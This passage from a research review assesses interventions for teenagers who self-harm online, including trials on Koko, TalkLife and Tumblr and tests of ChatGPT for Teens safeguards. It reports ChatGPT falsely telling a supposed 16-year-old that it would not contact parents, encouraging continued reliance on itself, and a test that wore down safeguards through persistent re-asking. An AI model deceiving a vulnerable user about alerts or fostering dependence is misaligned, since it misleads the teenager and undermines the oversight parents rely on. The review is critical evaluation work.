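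The trial would have to include teenagers who self-harm, with people ready to step in if someone was in danger. Getting parental permission would be difficult for teenagers who have told no one, because their parents don't know about the self-harm.

The main outcomes should be whether participants harm themselves less and whether they tell a person they trust about the self-harm. Researchers would also need to record how soon participants tell the chatbot, how much time they spend with friends and family, and how they cope when access ends. The study should follow participants for several months after that, since a teenager who seems well while using the chatbot every night may not be well without it.

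This would take far more people than most of the studies above. Suppose 20% of teenagers with a neutral chatbot told someone about their self-harm, and a warm one raised this to 25%. Researchers would need about 1,100 teenagers in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

Some attachment might be acceptable if the warm chatbot led more teenagers to confide in a person, but not, however much they liked the chatbot, if they confided more in it and less in everyone else.

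## What moves people towards help: trials in online communities

Researchers have already run randomized trials in online communities, though with more modest aims than the trial just described. Some encouraged people in crisis to contact a helpline, and others offered peer support or a short self-help course. The table ranks the main responses by how well researchers have tested them, not by how well they work.

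| Response | Best evidence | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering doubts about helplines | Two large randomized trials | Reported use of crisis services in one, clicks on a helpline link in the other | More reported use, but no more clicks |
| A peer support app | One small randomized trial | Self-harm | Slightly less self-harm |
| Short self-help courses | Ratings before and after, plus randomized trials of longer versions | Hopelessness, self-hatred, wish to stop self-harming | Better straight afterwards |
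| Teaching users to talk safely about suicide | Two pilots without control groups | Confidence and willingness to step in | Better |
| Clinicians on social media | One randomized trial, with results expected in early 2027 | Suicidal thoughts | Not yet known |
| Removing or blurring content | Surveys and observation | Exposure and mood | Unclear |

### The Koko trial

Many platforms automatically show crisis hotlines to anyone who searches for or posts about suicide. But little research has examined whether young people use them, as Cohen, Dobias and colleagues (2023) noted in *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources*, a randomized trial of a short intervention on social media.

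The largest trial took place on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and other users help them see those situations differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied 39,450 people who signed up over six weeks in 2017. Koko randomly assigned each person to one of two versions of the app on arrival. It didn't record their ages, but users in a separate survey averaged 18.

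Of the 29,304 people who went on to post something, software and human moderators flagged 1,580 as possibly in crisis. They then went through these steps:

1. Koko messaged them immediately and asked what was troubling them most. People who named something serious, such as self-injury, also answered questions about their risk of suicide.
2. Koko showed everyone a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then went back to using the app.
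3. The other group had to say honestly how likely they were to try the services. Those who answered "very likely" also went back to the app.
4. The rest saw five common reasons for not using a crisis service and could tap on any of them.
5. Each reason led to a short reply that took the worry seriously and gave some facts. People who feared that a helpline would call the police, for example, learned that this kind of rescue happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

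The last two steps are a barrier-reduction intervention, a short automated exchange in which a person says why they would not use a helpline and receives a reply that addresses that concern.

Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the services. The most common reason the others gave was that they just wanted to chat (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police involved (42.5%) and feeling their thoughts were too intense (30.7%).

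Koko sent a follow-up survey five hours later, and people typically opened it about 11 hours after seeing the list. The headline 23% increase in the use of crisis services is a relative figure and covers only the 41.3% who replied. The absolute difference depends on what one assumes about those who didn't.

| People counted | Used a service, with the exchange | Used a service, list only | Difference |
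|---|---|---|---|
| The 652 who replied | 48.9% | 39.8% | 9.1 points |
| All 1,580 | 20.5% | 16.1% | 4.4 points |

The second row counts all 928 people who didn't reply as not using a service. Koko would have to offer the exchange to 11 people for one more to use a service on the first row's figures, or to 23 on the second row's. That is a useful gain for something that costs almost nothing to run, but in both rows most people who received the exchange still didn't use a service.

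Crisis text lines were more than three times as popular as phone hotlines among those who replied. This fits with forum users' reports that they find typing easier than talking.

The trial measured whether people said they had tried a service, not whether it helped or whether they harmed themselves that night. Calling may help. The review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* found nine studies of telephone helplines, and all reported less suicidal distress after the call. But some callers might have felt better even without calling.

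It's also unclear which part of the exchange worked. People who looked at more of the reasons were no more likely to use a service, so the blunt question in step 3 may have been enough. Morris co-founded Koko, which is another reason to want an independent test.

The software caught only 64% of the crisis posts in a test set, so many people in crisis would never see the exchange. About a third of the people it flagged said they weren't in crisis or had been writing about someone else. Yet among those in this group who replied to the follow-up, more than 40% said they had used a crisis service, so someone who tells an app that it has misunderstood may still want its number for a crisis service.

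### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried the idea on the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test there for suicidal thoughts. Around 70% score above the threshold for severe thoughts, but fewer than 10% of test-takers go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

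The researchers randomized 1,222 people aged 16 and over who had severe suicidal thoughts and didn't expect to contact the helpline. Everyone chose their reason from a list. One group then read general advice, while the other read a message addressing their reason, with quotes from counsellors and someone who had sought help. Nearly half of the 772 people who finished were aged 16 to 24.

The trial did not replicate Koko's effect on behaviour. At the end, 33.1% of those who read a tailored message clicked through to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who read the general advice. A rough calculation from these figures puts the true difference between 9 points in favour of the general advice and 4 points in favour of the tailored message. A 9-point improvement, like the one among Koko users who replied, is therefore unlikely.

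The tailored messages did make people say they were more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale). But stated intentions don't reliably predict what people do. In the Koko trial, 31% of those who had said they were "very likely" to use a service reported at follow-up that they hadn't.

There are several possible explanations for the different results:

- Both Dutch groups had to think about what was stopping them. If the question was what worked on Koko, both groups got the benefit.
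- The Dutch trial counted immediate clicks, while Koko asked people hours later what they had done. Some Dutch participants may have called the next day.
- The Dutch messages had a harder job. The most common reason people gave was that their problems weren't serious enough. Koko's researchers had deliberately left out a similar belief, that people weren't in danger and could handle things themselves, because they couldn't know whether it was wrong.

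About a third of each Dutch group clicked through to the helpline, even though the trial had excluded anyone who already expected to make contact. The last page had two buttons, one to leave and one to reach the helpline. A simple choice at the right moment may matter more than a carefully written message. This can't be confirmed from the trial, because everyone saw the buttons, and study volunteers may be more willing to click than other visitors.

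Repeating the exchange may not help either. Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, put a version of it in a phone app for 74 American adults with recent suicidal thoughts. Over two weeks, the tool appeared 221 times to 36 of them. They responded 87% of the time, but none reported using a crisis service afterwards. Their most common reasons for not using one were that it wouldn't help, that they wanted to handle things themselves, and that it would take too much time or effort.

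This is less damning than it sounds, because the tool appeared whenever someone rated their suicidal intent above 1 out of 10, so it often reached people who may not have needed a crisis service at that moment. Coppersmith and colleagues also cite another trial in which a short automated exchange increased reported use of crisis resources. But an exchange that works once with a stranger may become easy to dismiss by the sixth time.

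A chatbot could run this exchange almost unchanged, and could also respond to worries that aren't on a list of five. The hardest reason to answer would probably be "I just want to chat", because the chatbot already offers that. Another reason for caution is that in Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of adult AI users, suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link to whether users contacted a professional.

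### Less self-harm on a peer support app

Contacting a helpline is only a step towards what most people hope for, which is less self-harm. *Use of a Mobile Peer Support App Among Young People* (Kruzan, Whitlock and colleagues, 2022) measured self-harm itself, in a trial that tested whether a community could help. Janis Whitlock had previously led the early study of self-injury message boards.

The 131 participants were aged 16 to 25. All had injured themselves within the past three months and more than six times in the past year. People with current suicidal thoughts couldn't take part. The researchers asked roughly half of the participants to post or comment at least three times a week for eight weeks on TalkLife, a public peer support app. The others received weekly emails with information about self-injury.

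| Average over the eight weeks | TalkLife | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of self-injury (0 to 7) | 1.30 | 1.62 |
| Confidence about being able to change (1 to 10) | 6.28 | 5.67 |
| Sense of belonging (higher is better) | 15.91 | 14.44 |

All three differences were statistically significant, but small or moderate. On the frequency scale, 0 means no self-injury that week and 1 means once. The groups did not differ in urges to self-injure, conversations about self-injury with people offline, interest in therapy or attitudes towards professional help. TalkLife may therefore have helped people injure themselves less without making them more likely to tell someone in person.

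I'd be cautious about even the main result. At the start, the TalkLife group felt more socially connected and had much more positive attitudes towards professional help (25.5 against 16.5 on a scale from 5 to 35). Random assignment would almost never produce a gap that large, so something may have gone wrong in the allocation or the data. The analysis of self-injury did not adjust for either difference. If the app was responsible for the improvement, one might also expect people who used it more to improve more, but they did not.

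Kruzan and colleagues report that the difference in self-injury was still significant two months after the trial. But that analysis combined the follow-up surveys with those from the eight weeks of use, so it doesn't show that the benefit lasted.

Of the successful responses, this is the hardest to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot has no other members for a user to belong with or support. A chatbot could instead introduce a teenager to a well-run peer community, although the trial gives no evidence on how a 13-year-old would do there.

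### Short courses on Tumblr

A single-session intervention is an exercise that takes a few minutes and is meant to help after one use. It suits online communities because many people in distress won't come back for a second session.

Dobias, Morris and Schleider (2022), in *Single-Session Interventions Embedded Within Tumblr*, studied three such courses, each lasting five to eight minutes. When someone searched Tumblr for a mental health topic, the site showed them links to helplines and Koko's bot sent them a direct message. If they told the bot they were struggling with self-harm, it offered more crisis lines and a course called Project SAVE.

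Project SAVE explains how changing behaviour can change thoughts and feelings, presents accounts from teenagers who have dealt with self-hatred or self-harm, and suggests other ways to cope. At the end, users write advice for someone else, which gives them a small version of the helping role that members of self-harm communities value.

In Project SAVE's first months on Tumblr, people started it 2,961 times and finished it 1,652 times (56%). The analysis covered 1,194 completions by teenagers, who were 15.7 years old on average, younger than the participants in the trials above. Their average self-hatred fell from 5.69 to 5.07 on a seven-point scale. Their average wish to stop self-harming rose from 2.63 to 2.97 on a five-point scale, which was still only near the midpoint.

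The study had no control group, and only people who reached the end gave ratings. If the 44% who left felt no better, the average benefit among everyone who started was considerably smaller than among those who finished. Some may also have felt better because eight minutes had passed. Only 27 of the 1,194 described themselves as male, so the course reached almost no boys.

Randomized trials of longer versions make a real effect more plausible. Dobias and colleagues describe a trial with 565 participants in which a 30-minute version of Project SAVE reduced self-hatred and increased the wish to stop self-harming more than a comparison programme did, immediately afterwards. In another trial, with 2,452 adolescents, a 20-to-30-minute course on taking enjoyable and meaningful action reduced symptoms of depression three months later. Tumblr users who finished the shorter version of that course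 became less hopeless, but only about a quarter of those who started it did so.

The wider evidence is also encouraging, though less so for self-harm. Northwestern University's *single session interventions significantly reduce mental health issues for youth and adults* (2025) describes 24 systematic reviews covering 415 trials. Of these reviews, 83% found a benefit for at least one outcome, such as anxiety, depression or taking up treatment. That is a fairly low standard, since a benefit for a single outcome was enough, and self-harm was not among the outcomes listed.

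Researchers are also testing single sessions that help a person plan for a crisis. In *Feasibility trial of a single session of crisis response planning*, Allan, Khazem and colleagues randomized 51 teenagers aged 14 to 18 with recent suicidal thoughts to one of three sessions, including a chat-based version. With about 17 people in each group, the trial can show whether the session is practical, but can't reliably show whether it prevents self-harm.

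Short courses should transfer to chatbots fairly easily. Tumblr users often left when asked to write something during a course, but someone talking to a chatbot is already writing. Experts can check a fixed course before anyone uses it, and the course ends, while an open conversation with a chatbot may not. Designers can also learn from trials with young people. Orygen's *How effective is artificial intelligence (AI) in youth mental health interventions?* had found twelve controlled trials of AI chatbots by the end of April 2026.

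Project SAVE is a fixed course that concentrates on self-hatred. One Tumblr user complained that it didn't fit them, because they were self-harming in response to overwhelming events in their life. A chatbot could notice that and suggest a different exercise, although it might also choose badly.

### Teaching young people to answer one another

Many of the replies in self-harm communities come from teenagers who want to help but don't know what to say. #chatsafe, an Australian programme, tries to teach them. It consists of guidelines on talking safely about suicide online and a social media campaign based on them. Young people helped to develop both. The guidelines cover how to share one's own experience, how to respond to someone who may be suicidal, and what to post after a death. A second edition added self-harm, according to *Can #chatsafe support parents and carers beyond Australia?*

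The campaign has reached millions of people, but reach is weak evidence that it changes how they behave. Two pilots examined this more directly. The first sent posts to young people for 12 weeks. The 189 who completed all the surveys became more confident that they could step in if someone seemed suicidal, and more willing to do so.

The second pilot was for young people who knew of a recent suicide or suicide attempt. *Acceptability and Potential Impact of the #chatsafe Suicide Postvention Response* (La Sala, Pirkis and colleagues, 2023) found similar improvements among 266 participants after six weeks and recorded no harmful effects. The lack of recorded harm matters because people sometimes worry that any message about suicide could upset those recently affected by a suicide or an attempt.

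Neither pilot had a control group. In the second, the share of participants who had seen graphic images of suicide in the previous four weeks fell from 22.6% to 12.8%. They may have followed the campaign's advice to take breaks from social media, or the platforms may have been removing more images. More than 40% of participants also dropped out before the second survey.

*Testing the Impact of the #chatsafe Intervention* (Robinson, La Sala and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for a randomized trial that would send 400 people aged 16 to 25 either #chatsafe posts or posts about sexual health, three a week for eight weeks. The trial was due to finish in June 2024, and *The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* later reported that its results were being prepared for publication. A Dutch version with about 400 people is also planned, according to FindATrial's *Improving safe communication about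 suicide for young people on social media*.

The Australian trial's main outcome is how safely participants say they communicate about suicide, measured with a questionnaire that the researchers designed themselves. Even a clear success wouldn't show whether the people who receive participants' replies harm themselves less.

The guidelines could help companies decide how a chatbot should reply to someone who mentions suicide. The campaign is harder to apply to chatbots, because it works by improving what other young people say. It might still help a friend respond when a teenager confides in them after talking to a chatbot.

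### Clinicians on social media

Services can also reach young people on the platforms they already use. *Recruitment of Participants and Delivery of Online Mental Health Resources* reports a pilot trial in which researchers sent depressed Tumblr users, aged 17.5 on average, links to support services. Of the 11 in the intervention group who completed the survey, seven found this acceptable and four used the links. No one asked the researchers to stop contacting them, but the sample is too small to conclude much more.

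A French trial tests a more ambitious approach, in which a team of nurses and psychologists talks to suicidal young people through Facebook Messenger (Morgiève, Manon and colleagues, 2026, *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation*). The young person makes the first contact, often after seeing an advert. A clinician then assesses their risk, offers support and works on whatever is stopping them from seeking help. Once they trust each other enough, the clinician suggests moving to a phone call and then to in-person care.

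The control group receives a list of services matched to their level of risk, much like a good crisis referral, so the trial will show what a human conversation adds. The main outcome is the intensity of suicidal thoughts after three months, and the researchers will also record suicide attempts and use of health services.

Recruitment began in October 2022, and 375 of the planned 386 people had joined by December 2025, or about ten a month. The researchers expect to publish their first results in early 2027. Participants are 18 to 25, so the results won't apply directly to younger teenagers. The trial also includes only people who were willing to contact a professional.

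The design could transfer well to chatbots. A company could let a clinician join the conversation in the same window, so a frightened teenager wouldn't have to dial a number and start again. This might suit people who "just want to chat" better than a list of helplines. But it would be expensive. The French team also works limited hours, so anyone who writes at night has to wait or call the national helpline.

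### Removing, blurring and closing

The responses so far all add something to a community. Platforms also remove or hide material by deleting posts, blocking hashtags, blurring images and closing groups. To know whether this helps, researchers need to find out what users do next. Users might see less harmful material, or they might disguise their words, uncover blurred images or go somewhere with no moderators.

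Blocking words is difficult because people don't always use the obvious ones. The system that offered courses on Tumblr looked for more than 1,300 search terms and variations, including slang and deliberate misspellings, which suggests that a short list of banned hashtags would miss a lot. This variety doesn't show that bans cause people to invent new terms, since communities develop their own slang anyway. As on Tumblr, a platform can use such a list to offer help as well as to block searches.

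Blocking searches would not prevent most exposure. Orygen's *Over half of Australians exposed to self-harm and suicide-related content* reports that only 19% of people in the Australian survey by Robinson and colleagues had searched for such content, while more than half had seen it. Across all ages, 63% said seeing it made their mood worse. Platforms might therefore help more people by keeping this content out of feeds, and people who never wanted to see it have little reason to get around that restriction.

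The effect of blurring depends on who uncovers the image. Suppose 100 people come across a blurred picture and 70 leave it covered. If the other 30 include nearly everyone who has recently self-harmed, the blur has mostly protected the people at lowest risk. A platform could test this by blurring images for a random half of its users, then comparing the two groups' mood and self-harm as well as their clicks.

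Closing a group may protect people who would have joined later, but its current members often rely on one another. After it closes, some may stop talking about self-harm online, and others may move to a space with fewer rules. Researchers can't tell which by counting posts on the original platform, because people who recover and people who move both disappear from the data. They would need to follow the same people across platforms, which is hard when most use pseudonyms.

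Lavis and Winter observed on Instagram that removing a post can also remove a cry for help. A platform could reduce that loss by hiding the post from other users while still offering support to the person who wrote it, though friends who might have helped would not see it.

Companies can block topics or make a chatbot refuse to discuss them, much as platforms ban hashtags. Users can get around these limits too, by rewording their messages or switching to another app, as a few of the teenagers who left Character.AI did. Switching may be easier than leaving an online community for someone who uses a general-purpose assistant and isn't attached to a particular character, because she has no group of friends to leave behind.

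## What safeguards in AI products achieve: tests and early use

AI companies have added safeguards for teenagers, such as crisis referrals, parental alerts and age prediction. For a safeguard to work, the system has to detect that something is wrong and respond usefully, and then the teenager or a parent has to act. The tests below show how products respond, but none measured whether anyone self-harmed less.

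### The assessment of ChatGPT for Teens

Most of the recent evidence concerns ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026. It is a set of instructions, filters and features within ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. ChatGPT turns them on for accounts known or suspected to belong to someone aged 13 to 17.

The most detailed test is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). The institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts in July and early August, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch.

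The institute rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for under-18s and asked OpenAI to keep them off it. But ChatGPT generally refused to help with self-harm, concealment or extreme dieting, and clinicians judged many of its replies sound. The rating had more to do with how unreliably it recognized a crisis and brought in other people, and with features that protected teenagers less than parents would expect.

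Another group got much worse replies in an October test, described in Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*. The Center for Countering Digital Harm, which ran the test, is the campaign group that tested ChatGPT in 2025 under the name Center for Countering Digital Hate. Researchers asked 30 questions from each of four accounts registered to 13-year-olds and judged 49 of the 120 first answers harmful (41%). When the first answer was safe, they kept trying for up to 20 minutes, which raised the total to 98 of 120 (82%). The higher figure measures how well the safeguards withstand a persistent user, not how often teenagers get harmful answers. OpenAI said it was reviewing the findings and argued that the group doesn't apply its method consistently across AI products.

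Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). The institute discloses its industry funding in its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) and says it has complete editorial independence. Money from OpenAI would more likely make the institute lenient than harsh, though money from OpenAI's rivals might not.

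A more serious weakness, which the institute acknowledges, is that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between July and September, so the before-and-after comparison can't isolate the effect of the teen settings. The institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed with one another.

### Crisis referral

Before the test, three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged that 201 of the Youth AI Safety Institute's 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent these prompts from accounts registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent.

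| What the reply contained | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Referral to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of these three | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The institute's headline finding, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals, refers to the 26% of replies after the launch that contained none of the three resources. The share containing at least one fell only slightly, from 77% before the launch to 74% after it, a difference of about six prompts.

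Hotline referrals fell more overall, but the change depended on the topic. For depression, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% to 3%. For suicide and self-harm, it fell from 88% to 77%, though the share offering any of the three resources stayed at 88%. For substance use, the share naming a hotline rose from 4% to 58%.

These changes may not have made ChatGPT worse for teenagers, because it also more often encouraged them to tell a trusted adult. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey of adults, suggestions to talk to someone they knew were more closely linked to getting help than crisis referrals. Someone who needs urgent medical help should also be told that they need it.

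More worryingly, ChatGPT asked far fewer questions. Before the launch, virtually all its replies to the 201 prompts included a question, usually to check on the person's safety, but afterwards only 13% did. If a chatbot doesn't ask whether someone is hurt now, it can't tell a bad memory from an emergency. The replies also became about half as long but harder to read. Their reading level rose from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade, which is too hard for many 13-year-olds.

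ChatGPT still invited users to keep chatting, even in a crisis. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, the app prompted the user to rate it on the App Store.

ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, though the clinicians thought none of them called for one. A teenager who has seen the same hotline number many times may no longer notice it when she needs it.

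OpenAI disputes the finding on hotlines, saying its own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the same period (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). Both claims could be true if more teenagers used ChatGPT or talked about distress, because it could then display more hotlines in total while naming one in a smaller share of the conversations that called for it. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing that share.

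Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they had become better at handling explicit messages about suicide and self-harm, but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions. A teenager who describes weeks without sleep or pleasure may therefore get less help than one who says outright that she self-harms.

Even a well-timed referral may not lead to a call. Companies could add the Koko trial's short exchange about people's doubts, then measure whether more teenagers contact a service.

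### Parental alerts

To receive alerts from ChatGPT, a parent has to create an account and link it to the teenager's. Software looks for signs that the teenager might be at risk, and a small team of trained reviewers decides whether to contact the parent. If they do, the parent gets a warning by email, text or phone notification, but not the conversation. OpenAI added alerts about eating disorders on 10 September.

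In an earlier test, in November 2025, these alerts took at least 24 hours to arrive, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. The 2026 tests had mixed results.

| Test | Linked teen accounts | Alerts to parents |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute, before launch | One, used for several weeks (990 prompts) | Two, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message |
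| Youth AI Safety Institute, after launch | One, used for several weeks (450 prompts) | Two, each within an hour of testing on the topic |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, new accounts | More than a dozen, used for between five minutes and an hour | None |
| Center for Countering Digital Harm | Four new accounts, linked for at least a day | Two parents alerted within 15 minutes, two never alerted |

The Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that ChatGPT's alerts to parents seem to depend on weeks of sensitive conversations, not on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager who had only used ChatGPT for homework could disclose a crisis without ChatGPT alerting her parents.

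OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and that most of the institute's testing may have finished too early. The institute checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, and it stands by its conclusion.

The October test described by Brinsa suggests that neither explanation is complete. Two parents received alerts within 15 minutes of the first questions about suicide and self-harm, although the accounts were new. One of the institute's alerts came from testing on 28 August, three days after its second round began. Alerts therefore don't seem to require weeks of account history. But the American and Canadian parents in the October test received no alerts, though researchers kept checking for at least five days after it ended. The three-hour delay can't explain this, because all four accounts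 had been linked for at least a day.

Outsiders can't tell whether the software missed those conversations or a reviewer decided against an alert. One critic quoted by Engadget asked how many chats OpenAI flags and how long reviewers spend on each. A faster system is possible, at least on a smaller scale. The institute says that when it tested mental health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

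Alerts also reach only families who set them up. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* says that parental controls don't help most families, because people don't understand or adopt them. Teenagers can unlink their accounts, though their parents are then notified, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Now Has Safety Features For Teens*.

### What a promise of privacy changes

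Even a reliable alert could do harm if it stopped teenagers from confiding at all. Research on medical confidentiality gives some idea of how many teenagers an alert might put off. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 high school students in Massachusetts, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents. A quarter said they would forgo health care in some situations if their parents might find out.

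*Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (Ford, Millstein and colleagues, 1997) describes a randomized trial with 562 students at three Californian high schools. Each student listened to a recording of a medical appointment in which the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or didn't mention it.

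Of those promised confidentiality, either complete or with exceptions, 46.5% said they would disclose sensitive information about sexuality, substance use and mental health, compared with 39% of those whose doctor didn't mention confidentiality. The type of promise also affected whether they would go back to the doctor. With complete confidentiality, 72% would return, compared with 62% when there were exceptions and 53% when the doctor didn't mention confidentiality.

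A chatbot that sends alerts can honestly promise confidentiality only with exceptions. The trial suggests that stating those exceptions would put off some teenagers but might still work better than leaving them to guess. But the students were imagining a visit to a doctor in the 1990s, so the effect may be much larger or smaller for a chatbot. *A Matter of Trust*, a review of confidentiality in the treatment of young people with mental disorders, also found that even a brief conversation about confidentiality seems to make adolescents more willing to disclose. Many remained unsure, however, which topics a doctor might tell their parents about.

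ChatGPT's users are also told little about what triggers an alert to parents. When Engadget asked for examples of conversations about eating disorders that would trigger one, OpenAI said only that signs of possible "serious self-harm" could do so. In one of the institute's tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it wouldn't contact parents, although alerts were on. A false promise like this might persuade a teenager to say more, but if her parents then get an alert, she has good reason never to confide in ChatGPT again.

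**The case for telling a parent** is strongest when a teenager is in immediate danger. A parent can stay with her or take her to hospital, which no chatbot can do. Some of the East London pupils who had dreaded anyone finding out also felt better understood once someone did.

The case against alerting parents is strongest when the teenager isn't in immediate danger, or when problems at home contribute to their distress. An alert to an abusive parent could put a child at greater risk. Teenagers who expect an alert may also describe their distress more vaguely or use an account that isn't linked to a parent's, which makes them harder to help.

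Whether alerts do more good than harm depends on how many teenagers they protect and how many they silence. Suppose 1,000 teenagers would tell a chatbot about self-harm if it were private, and alerts put off 100 of them. Little would be lost if those 100 told a friend instead, but if they told no one, alerts would have to help quite a few of the other 900 to make up for it. No study has measured how many teenagers alerts protect or how many they silence. Researchers could gather useful evidence from schools that use software to scan pupils' accounts for signs of self-harm, by comparing what pupils write and whom they tell with and without monitoring.

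As a compromise, the chatbot could explain the limits of privacy early, tell the teenager before it contacts anyone, and let her choose another trusted adult when a parent would be unsafe. This would need testing too, since some teenagers would close the app as soon as they saw the warning.

### Age prediction

Teen safeguards don't help someone whose account lists her age as 19. In January 2026, OpenAI said it would automatically move users who seemed to be under 18 to a teen version of ChatGPT. It estimates age with a model that uses signals such as how long the account has existed, when the person uses ChatGPT, what they talk about and the age they give.

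The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT would switch several accounts registered to 19-year-olds to its teen version. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects like puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, once giving the correct age, but none of the accounts switched. A parent who saw such a reply might wrongly assume the teen protections were on.

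OpenAI told Fried that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction, so the test was too short to show that the accounts would never have switched. OpenAI also says it gives users some extra content protections while it decides, though these are weaker than those in the teen version. Two weeks is still a long wait for someone who signs up because she is in crisis.

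OpenAI has some reason to be careful about moving accounts to its teen version. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 accounts registered to adults belong to teenagers. A system that caught 80% of the teenagers and wrongly flagged 5% of the adults would move 40 teenagers and about 48 adults. Those adults would have to verify their age through an outside company to switch back. OpenAI could ease this problem by applying the crisis safeguards to everyone, since adults in distress need them too.

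Even if age prediction correctly identified a teenager who had registered as an adult, it wouldn't turn on parental alerts, because she is unlikely to have linked her account to a parent's.

### Reminders to take a break

ChatGPT for Teens also reminds users to take breaks, but the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers saw only two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts. Both appeared in single conversations of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions with close to 400 prompts spread over several chats. The reminders therefore seem to depend on the length of a chat rather than total time on the app. A teenager who starts a new chat for each worry could spend the whole evening on the app without seeing one.

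Parents with a linked account can also set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable. This worked better in the tests, although testers could get around it by changing a device setting. Quiet Hours may help with lost sleep, but parents will usually choose the hours when a distressed teenager has the fewest people to talk to. The app could still show a crisis line while it is blocked.

### Reminders that a chatbot isn't human

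An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for chatbots to remind users frequently during emotionally sensitive conversations that they are talking to a machine, instead of telling them only once at the start.

The researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo disagree. In an opinion paper from February 2026, they argue that reminding people they're talking to a chatbot is unlikely to do much for those who knowingly chose one, and could increase the distress of those who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* describes the paper.

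They also told The Independent that people may confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't tease them or turn the whole school against them. Reminding people that it isn't human might therefore encourage them to disclose more and become more attached. The Reddit posts by teenagers partly fit this argument, since some of the teenagers became attached to characters they knew were artificial.

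By contrast, *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which people shared more personal information, and felt more supported, when they believed the chatbot was a person. The two findings could apply to different people. Someone with nothing to hide may open up more to a person, while a teenager who fears gossip may prefer a machine.

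Neither side has tested reminders on teenagers who self-harm. The two researchers want studies of how reminders affect emotional dependence and how best to word them (Michigan State University, 2026). Timing probably matters too. "I'm an AI, so I can't come and check on you, but your sister could" gives a teenager a reason to fetch her sister, but a standard notice that she is talking to an AI might only hurt her if it appears just after she has said that nobody cares about her.

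### Limits on friend-like talk

OpenAI's rules for under-18s prohibit ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested this with 168 prompts on accounts for a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch. ChatGPT consistently refused romantic and sexual role-play, but it had also done so before the launch.

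Otherwise, the launch made little difference to how friendly ChatGPT was. It still claimed to have a favourite colour and agreed to talk all night, though it mentioned the importance of sleep. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to ChatGPT too much, it took the concern seriously but added, "You don't have to stop talking to me." ChatGPT reliably suggested telling a trusted adult when a tester described a risk from another person, but rarely when the possible problem was the teenager's relationship with ChatGPT.

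The institute also criticises phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me" because they imply feelings. This seems too strict. A teenager who has just mentioned self-harm for the first time needs some sign that it was right to speak up, and "it's good that you told someone" would give that sign without claiming an emotion. A colder reply could also make some teenagers leave, since most adolescents in Kim and colleagues' experiment preferred the friend-like style.

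Companies can more safely remove lines that present a chatbot as a rival to other people. ChatGPT doesn't need to promise constant company or tell a teenager that her friends are wrong to worry. No one has yet tested whether removing such lines makes teenagers rely on chatbots less.

### Barring minors

Some organisations think no safeguard makes companion apps safe enough for teenagers. The Jed Foundation's *Why AI Companions Are Risky* calls for a ban on AI companions for under-18s, arguing that they create unhealthy attachments and keep young people from those who could help.

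Character.AI has come closest to doing this voluntarily. In 2025 it stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). This removed a risk for the teenagers it could identify as under 18, but there seems to be no study of what they did next. Some may have spent more time with friends, and others may have lied about their age or moved to an app with fewer safeguards.

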